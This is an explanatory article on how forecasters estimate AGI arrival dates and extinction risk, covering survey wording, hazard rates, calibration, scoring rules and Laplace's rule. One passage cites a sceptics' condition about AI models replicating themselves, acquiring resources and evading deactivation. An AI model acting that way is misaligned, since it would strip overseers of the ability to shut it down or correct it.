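# How forecasters put probabilities on near-term AGI and existential risk

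## What a forecast of AGI or extinction states, and what makes one good

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. Forecasters publish two kinds of estimate about it. One is a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the dates when AGI or a similar milestone might arrive. The other is the probability of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

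Timelines published in 2026 differed by decades. The AI Futures Project builds models of AI progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked a large panel of experts about AGI. The median expert's date was 2050, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

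Some of the gap arises because the two groups were forecasting different events. The panel's AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a tolerable cost. The groups also had different evidence. The panel answered in April and May, before METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated on 5 November that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years. Lifland and colleagues say the METR report was the biggest single reason they changed their minds, but even before the report, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

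Not everyone who read the report agreed with them. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark-based forecasts imply. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the matter by rereading METR's data.

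### A probability for something that happens once

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but there are no past cases of AGI from which to calculate the chance of extinction. AI researchers in a survey by the group AI Impacts gave a median 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) pointed out that these were expert judgements about an unprecedented risk, not a rate calculated from measured frequencies.

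Such a number expresses a degree of belief, which is usually given a precise meaning through betting. Someone whose degree of belief that AGI will arrive by 2040 is 60% regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it does, and would as soon buy the ticket at that price as sell it. If they also give 60% to AGI *not* arriving by 2040, they would pay another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 in that case. The two tickets together cost $1.20 and pay $1, so they would lose 20 cents whatever happens. Degrees of belief have to obey the laws of probability to avoid sure losses of this kind.

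This test checks only whether a person's probabilities are consistent. Someone who says 1% and someone who says 99% can both pass it, and only evidence can favour one estimate over the other. A ticket that pays out on extinction is purely a thought experiment, since nobody would be left to collect the money.

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gave a reason for stating forecasts as numbers in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). People who argue about AI policy already rely on forecasts, he said, but rarely say what theirs are, and a reference set of probabilities lets others see where they disagree. The institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) supplied such a set. Experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and generalists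 with strong forecasting records put it at 1%. Karger added that nobody yet knows how to elicit such low probabilities well.

Forecasters often convert probabilities into odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 90% is 9 to 1, and 10% is 1 to 9. Odds make differences near zero visible and make it easy to account for new evidence. If a finding is ten times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in one that is not, it multiplies the odds of disaster by ten.

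Karger described a similar case from a later project. A group of AI-risk sceptics began at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. They said they would move to about 1%, or 1 to 99, if an independent body concluded that AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. That finding would raise their probability by only about 0.9 percentage points, but would multiply their odds by about ten.

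### Reading a timeline

A timeline is a cumulative distribution that gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each date. This probability never falls as the date moves later. Here is an invented example, drawn up at the end of 2026.

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived | Average yearly chance since the previous row, given no arrival so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 10% | 3.5% |
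| 2032 | 25% | 5.9% |
| 2036 | 40% | 5.4% |
| 2040 | 50% | 4.5% |
| 2060 | 75% | 3.4% |
| 2100 | 90% | 2.3% |
| Ever | 94% | |

The 10% date is 2029, the 50% date, or median, is 2040, and the 90% date is 2100. The curve levels off at 94%, so this forecaster gives a 6% chance that AGI never comes. The headline would probably be "AGI by 2040", which omits the forecaster's 25% chance of AGI by 2032 and 25% chance that it hasn't arrived by 2060.

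The most likely year also differs from the median. The curve climbs five points a year between 2030 and 2032, faster than at any other time, so the most likely year falls about a decade before the median. Readers of Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario of runaway AI progress, often missed this distinction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

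The right-hand column gives what statisticians call the hazard rate, the chance of arrival in a given year if the milestone has not arrived before it. Write F(t) for the cumulative chance by the end of year t. The hazard in year t is then

(F(t) − F(t−1)) / (1 − F(t−1)).

If the invented curve rises from 25% at the end of 2032 to 29% at the end of 2033, the chance that AGI arrives during 2033 is 4% as seen from 2026. If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2033, that chance becomes 4 divided by 75, or about 5.3%. This conditional chance, called the hazard, peaks in the early 2030s on this curve and then declines. That shape fits a forecaster who thinks today's methods probably lack something important if they have not produced AGI by then.

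A timeline also shifts as years pass without AGI. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2032, the forecaster removes the 25% probability assigned to the years up to then and rescales the rest, which moves the median from 2040 to about 2048. A median that keeps moving later therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster reasoned badly, although it may be a sign that they gave the early years too much probability.

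The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions*, for example, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These figures imply a hazard of about 6% a year, both from 2027 to 2034 and from 2034 to 2045. The post attributes the remaining 25% partly to "a residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything".

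The panel's 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, just as the 2027 forecast is conditional on no deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the panel's forecast in two parts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. This arithmetic is approximate, because the medians of separate answers do not strictly multiply.

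### Calibration, resolution and scoring

One yes-or-no outcome can hardly show that a probability was wrong, because events given a 30% chance should still happen three times in ten. Judging forecasters takes many questions with known answers, and two separate qualities matter. The example that follows uses three invented forecasters and ten questions.

| | Questions 1–5 | Questions 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
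| Events that happened | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Ana's forecast for each | 50% | 50% |
| Ben's forecast for each | 80% | 20% |
| Cleo's forecast for each | 60% | 40% |

Ana gave each of ten events a 50% chance and five of them happened, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely. Ben is equally well calibrated, and he also separates the likely events from the unlikely ones, a quality called resolution. (This is different from a question "resolving", which means that its answer becomes known.) Cleo sorts the events exactly as Ben does, but her probabilities are too close to 50%, so the things she calls 60% likely happen 80% of the time. Anyone who knew her record could correct for this by moving her probabilities further from 50%. No such correction would make Ana's forecasts informative, because she gives every event the same probability.

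Ten questions are far too few to judge calibration. Even a forecaster whose 80% is exactly right will see three or fewer of five such events happen about a quarter of the time. The same caution applies to a surprise that Lifland and colleagues reported about their own work. They inferred from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. Events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25, so a single miss of this size does not prove that a model is badly calibrated, but it is a good reason to look for a fault, which they did.

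A scoring rule grades forecasts against outcomes, and a badly designed rule can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a tournament pays each entrant in proportion to the probability they put on whatever happened. An entrant who believes 70% and says so can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but the same entrant can expect 0.7 by claiming certainty. A *proper* scoring rule penalizes confident errors enough that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Good calibration and good resolution both improve the score.

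A forecaster's grade still depends on how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* remarks that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive. Organisers therefore compare forecasters on the same questions.

Comparisons like this identified the superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in past tournaments. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. By mid-2026 the best AI systems had roughly caught up with superforecasters on ordinary questions.

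It is much less certain how well such skill carries over to unusual questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treats this as an open problem for AI forecasters, which about a year earlier had done significantly worse on "if this, then what?" questions. Human superforecasters have been weak on questions about AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than other groups had.

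### Where the numbers come from

Forecasts of AGI and extinction come from a handful of sources:

- Surveys collect probabilities or dates from many people, often AI researchers, and report the average or middle answer.
- Forecasting crowds and prediction markets pool the estimates of volunteers, as the website Metaculus does, or read a probability off the prices at which traders bet.
- Trend lines extend a measured series, such as the length of software task that AI can complete, to the level that the forecaster equates with the milestone.
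- Simulations, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), calculate how quickly research would advance as AI takes over more of the work.
- Step-by-step arguments split an outcome such as extinction into stages and multiply the probability of each stage, given the ones before it.

Published forecasts often combine a model's output with the forecaster's own judgment. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, a member of the AI Futures Project, used a simulation to estimate when AI will be able to take over a leading company's coding. The result was a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were overconfident, given what the model leaves out, and put his own estimates at 60% and 80%.

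*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, observes that surveys, markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and treats their agreement as a stronger signal. But forecasters read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently. *My AI Opinions*, for example, mostly defers to the AI Futures Project. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five groups of forecasters, judges none of them especially reliable.

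### What forecasters of AGI have to do without

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's basic weaknesses. A weather forecaster can check a forecast the next day, and does so hundreds of times a year, but for forecasts of AGI-caused extinction, survival is only weak evidence about who was right. Suppose a reader in 2026 is evenly split between the XPT's 6% and its 1%. If humanity still exists in 2100, the reader should favour the lower figure by only about 51 to 49, because survival had a 94% chance under the first forecast and a 99% chance under the second. Claims about the near future are easier to test. If one forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2027 and another gives it 3%, a reader who began evenly split should favour the second by about 71 to 29 if the milestone hasn't happened by then.

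Forecasters could use similar events in place of the missing record, but there are few, and people disagree about which ones count. AGI could resemble the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread through most jobs, or it could speed up its own development in a way no earlier technology did.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and in the same post they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments acted on that call because they believed the forecast, 2027 might pass without such an AI. An alarming date could also attract investment and bring the event closer. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has partly addressed this problem by forecasting only what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the claim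 clearer, but if there is a serious slowdown, nobody will be able to score the forecast because its condition won't have been met.

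## Defining the event and wording the question

Every timeline depends on a test for when AGI has arrived, and the main groups of forecasters all use different tests. The choice of test can move the forecast date by decades. The latest survey by AI Impacts, a group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, asked two questions about machines outperforming human workers that sound almost the same. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2042 on one question and by 2098 on the other.

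### The tests in use

The 2042 date is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2098 date is for full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether employers have adopted it.

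The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions, each with four tests that a single AI system must pass. For "weakly general" AI, the system has to pass a text-based Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, match the top quarter of students on the maths section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and explore every room of the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. For the "first general AI system", it has to pass a two-hour Turing test with questioners who try to catch it out, assemble a detailed model car from instructions, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, and solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews.

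The detailed conditions in such lists can determine when a system qualifies. The SAT result only counts if the training data contained fewer than ten SAT papers, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet. 80,000 Hours objects that Metaculus's definition of AGI is too hard because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system that could do most remote jobs might still fail to build the car. It also considers the definition too easy because the list doesn't test for long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system might pass without being able to do most remote jobs.

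The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is about professional work. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts are mostly computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers. For the spring 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two criteria:

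- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, measured against 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the same publication describes the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Top human performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but a system could exceed it on the vast majority of tasks and still fail in whole occupations. The two detailed criteria are the better ones to quote with the panel's date, because the institute presents them as its definition.

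The AI Futures Project defines two of its milestones by what an AI company would prefer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an Automated Coder (AC) as AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would keep it rather than its human programmers. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is one that would be chosen over the best human researchers in a similar choice. Companies won't face either choice in practice, since they can keep both their people and their AI, so someone will have to judge what a company would have chosen. The project's much broader milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

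Some researchers think AGI is already here, if it is defined loosely enough. In early October 2026, the online publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, describing AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them (23 people) said such a system exists. The number is too small for the exact percentage to mean much, but it would be hard to find that many researchers who think machines can already do every occupation better than humans.

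### The latest dates

The table gives the most recent figures available for each milestone, with the event and the condition attached.

| Asked | Forecasters | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | HLMI | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2042 |
| December 2024 | The same survey | Full automation of labour | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2098 |
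| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | This happens before 2100, which has an 80% chance | 50% by 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | This happens before 2100, which has an 80% chance | 50% by 2047 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus users | "Weakly general" AI | None | 50% by August 2028 |
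| July 2026 | Metaculus users | "First general AI system" | None | 50% by October 2032 |
| August 2026 | Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | AC | Development as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030 |
| October 2026 | AI researchers polled by Cybernews (Playtech) | AGI, loosely defined | None | Median answer: three to five years away |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | SAR | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |
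| November 2026 | AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | TED-AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

The Metaculus dates come from the site's list of questions as of 26 July. Halstead's AC forecast predates METR's November report on Anthropic. The Cybernews figure differs in kind from the others because respondents did not have to say how confident they were. In that poll, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and 24.3% expected it within two years, a total of 46.6%, so the middle respondent chose the next option, three to five years.

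Headlines often replace the defined event with a more dramatic one. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as saying that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI rapidly improves AI. The remark was based on a forecast that an SAR will probably arrive in 2027. An SAR could start such a process, but how far it would get by the end of that year is a separate question, and the project's forecast for TED-AI is much less certain.

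Groups differ in their beliefs as well as their definitions, so the clearest evidence of how definitions affect forecasts comes from people who forecast several events. In spring 2026, the LEAP experts gave a 50% date of 2030 for AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, as measured on METR's benchmark. Their 50% date for AGI was 20 years later.

The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to the top two levels, where AI would rank with agriculture or the rise of humans. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, but it suggests that some panelists expect AI to transform society without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

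The superforecasters' answers in the 2022 XPT varied even more with the definition. 80,000 Hours reports that, on Metaculus's definition, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048 and a 50% chance by about 2060. A survey at the end of the tournament instead described AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would. The median answer was 13% by 2070. The survey also asked about AI so transformative that the world economy would, in some year, be more than 15% larger than in any earlier year. The median for that was 3.75% by 2070.

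### From a conditional date to an unconditional one

LEAP's median date of 2050 is conditional on a majority of panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. Allowing for the 20% chance that they won't agree, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Their unconditional median is the year when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50 / 0.80). That is halfway between their 50% for 2050 and their 75% for 2065, so linear interpolation gives about 2057 or 2058. For the superforecasters, the same adjustment gives a 40% chance by 2047.

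These results are approximate because each published figure is a median across people, and the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Here are two invented panels of three people each.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A, first member | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Panel A, second member | 80% | 20% | 16% |
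| Panel A, third member | 99% | 90% | 89% |
| **Panel A, median** | **80%** | **50%** | **30%** |
| Panel B, first member | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Panel B, second member | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Panel B, third member | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| **Panel B, median** | **80%** | **50%** | **50%** |

The true median for 2050 is 30% in Panel A and 50% in Panel B, but both panels would publish medians of 80% and 50% for the two questions, which a reader would multiply to get 40%. To find the true median, the organiser has to multiply each person's two answers and then take the median of the products. Multiplying averages instead of medians works only if the answers to the two questions are uncorrelated.

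### A share of experts reported as a probability

When quoting a forecast, it is easy to drop its conditions or to confuse an event with what people will say about it. The Forecasting Research Institute made a mistake of this kind in its first LEAP report, in 2025. Panelists had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels, outcompete any human software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario.

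But the institute had asked for the percentage of LEAP panelists who would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not for that probability. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, first caught the mistake, and the blogger titotal explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may well think the candidate is 90% likely to win.

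In fact the report ran together three questions:

1. How likely is rapid progress?
2. How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
3. What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The main text answered the first question, a footnote described the second, and the panelists had received the third. titotal shows with an example that even a perfect reasoner would answer them differently. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects the panel to recognise rapid progress 90% of the time if it happens, and to see it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her answer to the second question should be

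0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36.

If she instead thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not the event happens, the answer is 28%. Both figures are higher than the 23% probability she gives the event itself, because an unlikely event leaves more chances for a false alarm than for a miss.

For the third question she has to predict a share of people, and her best answer depends on how the institute will score it. Suppose she expects roughly 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The institute penalises the square of the error, so her best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by the probability of each case. In titotal's version of the example, that average is about 35%. If the institute penalised the absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case.

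Probably few panelists worked any of this out, because the question was three and a half pages long and consisted mostly of scenario descriptions. One superforecaster said publicly that he had misread it. Nobody can tell how many others misread it, so the 23% can't be converted into the experts' probability of rapid progress.

The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger defended the question's design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, but anyone can count the panelists' answers, so the institute can score forecasts of them. He also argued that the question separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from their prediction about everyone else. He added that the error had no large effect on the results because several pieces of evidence supported each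 of the report's five main findings.

titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but not that one question could do both jobs. Someone who answers 50% may expect rapid progress with even odds and trust the panel to notice, or may think the panelists will answer at random. titotal's remedy is to ask for the probability of each scenario directly, and then ask separate questions about the panel that can be scored. This seems right, and it costs only a little of the panelists' time.

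The correction doesn't address another of Bouchard's objections. Even the slow scenario has household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some modern homes by the end of 2030, which Bouchard considered very unlikely. Panelists who expect less progress still have to choose "slow" because it is the closest match. The institute intended this, but readers may take a vote for "slow" as a forecast that everything in the slow scenario will happen. The description could also lead panelists to think of that much progress as the minimum.

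The institute worded the AGI question of spring 2026 more clearly. It asked for the probability that more than half the panelists will agree that AGI exists, so the 80% is a probability, but of the panel's agreement rather than of AGI itself. Over 74 years, this probably makes little difference to the total, since a panel that fails to recognise AGI at first would have decades to change its mind. It could affect the date more, because experts may argue for years over whether a system meets the 90% criterion in every occupation. The institute plans to run the panel only until 2028, so unless it extends the project, forecasters who say 2050 are predicting the result of a vote that will not take place.

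### How AI Impacts surveys researchers

AI Impacts writes individually to people who have published at leading AI venues. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000 researchers from six venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part. For the latest round, in December 2024, it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (10%), according to Portfolio. It then removed responses from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The results came out in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old.

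Response rates this low raise the worry that people excited about AGI were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the effect is small. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents and looked up what it could about people who hadn't replied. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for this difference alone would make the survey's date slightly earlier.

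Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues. This may not matter much, since people working in the AI industry made forecasts similar to those of economists and academic computer scientists in LEAP's first three waves.

Respondents who get the HLMI question are randomly assigned one of two versions. In the *fixed-years* version, they give the probability that HLMI will exist after each of several periods, such as 10 or 20 years. In the *fixed-probabilities* version, they give the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The fixed-years version tends to produce later dates, although someone with a settled timeline in mind would describe the same curve in both. One possible reason is that the fixed-probabilities version assumes the chance will eventually reach 90%. Sarma and colleagues put the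 effect of framing at 10 to 15 years for a single definition.

To combine the answers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. They used gamma distributions, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters. If Fᵢ(t) is person i's fitted chance of HLMI by year t, the group's chance is

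F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

and the headline date is the year when F(t) reaches 50%. This isn't the date given by the median respondent. If three people put the chance by 2042 at 90%, 40% and 20%, the average is 50% and the group's date is 2042, though two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer.

Curve-fitting also produces dates that respondents never gave. Suppose someone puts the chance of HLMI at 10% within 10 years, 19% within 20 and 34% within 40. These answers fit a steady chance of about 1% a year, which gives a curve that reaches 50% after about 66 years, though the person may have no opinion about anything so distant. Every gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so the method cannot represent the view that HLMI may never arrive.

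AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used much the same method as the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and almost all its questions were identical to theirs. The changes between rounds are therefore more informative than any single date.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% date | Full automation of labour, 50% date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
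| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An early summary, *2022 AI expert survey results*, gave 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round. The table uses 2060 because the journal version of the 2023 paper, by Korzekwa and co-authors, describes its date of 2047 as 13 years earlier than the 2022 result. The date was 2061 in 2016, so it hardly changed for six years before moving sharply in the year ChatGPT was released. AI Impacts also expanded its pool from two venues to six between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the two groups weren't strictly alike. The 2024 round used the same six venues, and the date moved another five years.

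### Every task, but not every job

Researchers in the latest survey put full automation of labour 56 years after HLMI, a gap that is hard to justify. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, and full automation of labour should arrive no later than HLMI.

AI Impacts randomly assigns some respondents to questions about HLMI and others to questions about full automation, so the gap between the two forecasts doesn't require any individual to have contradicted themselves. But because the assignment is random, the two groups should have similar opinions about AI. If they do, the wording and order of the questions must account for nearly all of the gap.

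Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation takes longer because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. However, AI Impacts asks when occupations will be *automatable* and tells respondents to disregard adoption, though some may have considered it anyway. The order of the questions may also matter. Before the question about full automation, respondents consider several specific occupations and name one they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may well lead them to give later dates than people who have just read the phrase "every task". Portfolio reports that the survey team says it doesn't know why the gap is so large.

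The gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts is much smaller at the early end of the curves. In the 2023 survey, the researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, ten years later. The 50% dates were 69 years apart. Part of that 69-year gap could come from the curve-fitting, since the 50% date for full automation, 2116, is far beyond the periods AI Impacts asks about in the fixed-years version of the question.

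Press reports usually give only the HLMI date. AI Impacts acknowledged in *2022 AI expert survey results* that leaving out the answers on full automation is biased. Pooling the two sets of answers from 2024 would give a 50% date between 2042 and 2098. That range is very wide for what should be nearly the same event, so "AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2042" is far too precise.

### What wording doesn't explain

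Between 2022 and 2024, researchers' forecast dates came forward by 18 years for HLMI and by 66 for full automation. The questions were nearly the same, so wording can't explain the change. Researchers clearly came to expect both sooner, though they may be bad at predicting when they will happen.

Definitions also can't account for most of the gap between the LEAP panel and the AI Futures Project. An SAR only has to do AI research, so its date naturally comes before LEAP's date for AGI. TED-AI is a fairer comparison because it covers nearly all office work. It is probably harder to reach than LEAP's AGI, since it has to beat top experts rather than professionals at the 90th percentile. Yet Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

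LEAP's other requirements could add some delay. A company might keep its best system to itself for a while, the system might at first cost more than five times as much as human labour, and the panelists might be slow to agree. The AI Futures Project also leaves out a deliberate slowdown, which LEAP's experts could consider. A long international pause could add many years, but it would explain the gap only if the experts thought it very likely. The rest has to come from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve, and from the later evidence in the METR report.

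Some forecasters try to remove the effect of differing definitions by applying a common one to everyone's forecasts. FutureSearch, for example, compares researchers' forecasts of when AI could do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans. The comparison is approximate because the researchers' own definitions only partly match this one.

Forecasters would still disagree if they shared a definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

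## Estimating arrival dates from base rates and trend lines

Forecasters who agree on what AGI means still need a way to estimate its arrival date from evidence. The simplest method relies almost entirely on the fact that researchers have been trying to build AGI since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College and haven't succeeded. A more common method is to extend a measured trend.

### Seventy years without success

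The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His reasoning also works for an unbroken run of failures. Suppose that AGI has the same chance p of arriving in every year, that nobody knows p, and that at the outset every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. The chance of n years without AGI is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all those values:

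∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1).

By the same formula, the chance of n + m years without AGI is 1 / (n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1 / (n + 1) gives the chance that the next m years also fail, given that n years have failed already. Subtracting the result from 1 gives Laplace's rule for the chance of success within m more years:

m / (n + m + 1).

With 70 years of failure since 1956, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. The cumulative chance doesn't reach 50% until 2097, after another 71 years. Counting in months instead of years makes almost no difference (120/961), but the start date matters a great deal. Someone who thinks serious attempts began only with the deep learning boom of 2012 counts 14 failures and gets 10/25, or 40%.

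Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, identified the rule's main fault. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten, which is far too high for a field that had barely started. Davidson's remedy is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/X, and failures lower the estimate at the rate he prefers, the chance of success within m more years becomes

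m / (n + m + X − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where X = 2. The table applies the formula to the ten years from the end of 2026.

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12.3% | 27.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

If the chance of AGI in the first year of research is small, the start date and the long run of failures hardly affect the forecast. A forecaster who put that first-year chance at 1 in 300 would have given AGI a 3.2% chance of arriving in the decade after 1956. After 70 years of failure, the same forecaster would still give it 2.6% for the next decade. Davidson concludes that the absence of AGI so far is not strong evidence that AGI is far away. To get much below 5% for 2036 in his framework, a forecaster must have expected before research began that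 AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

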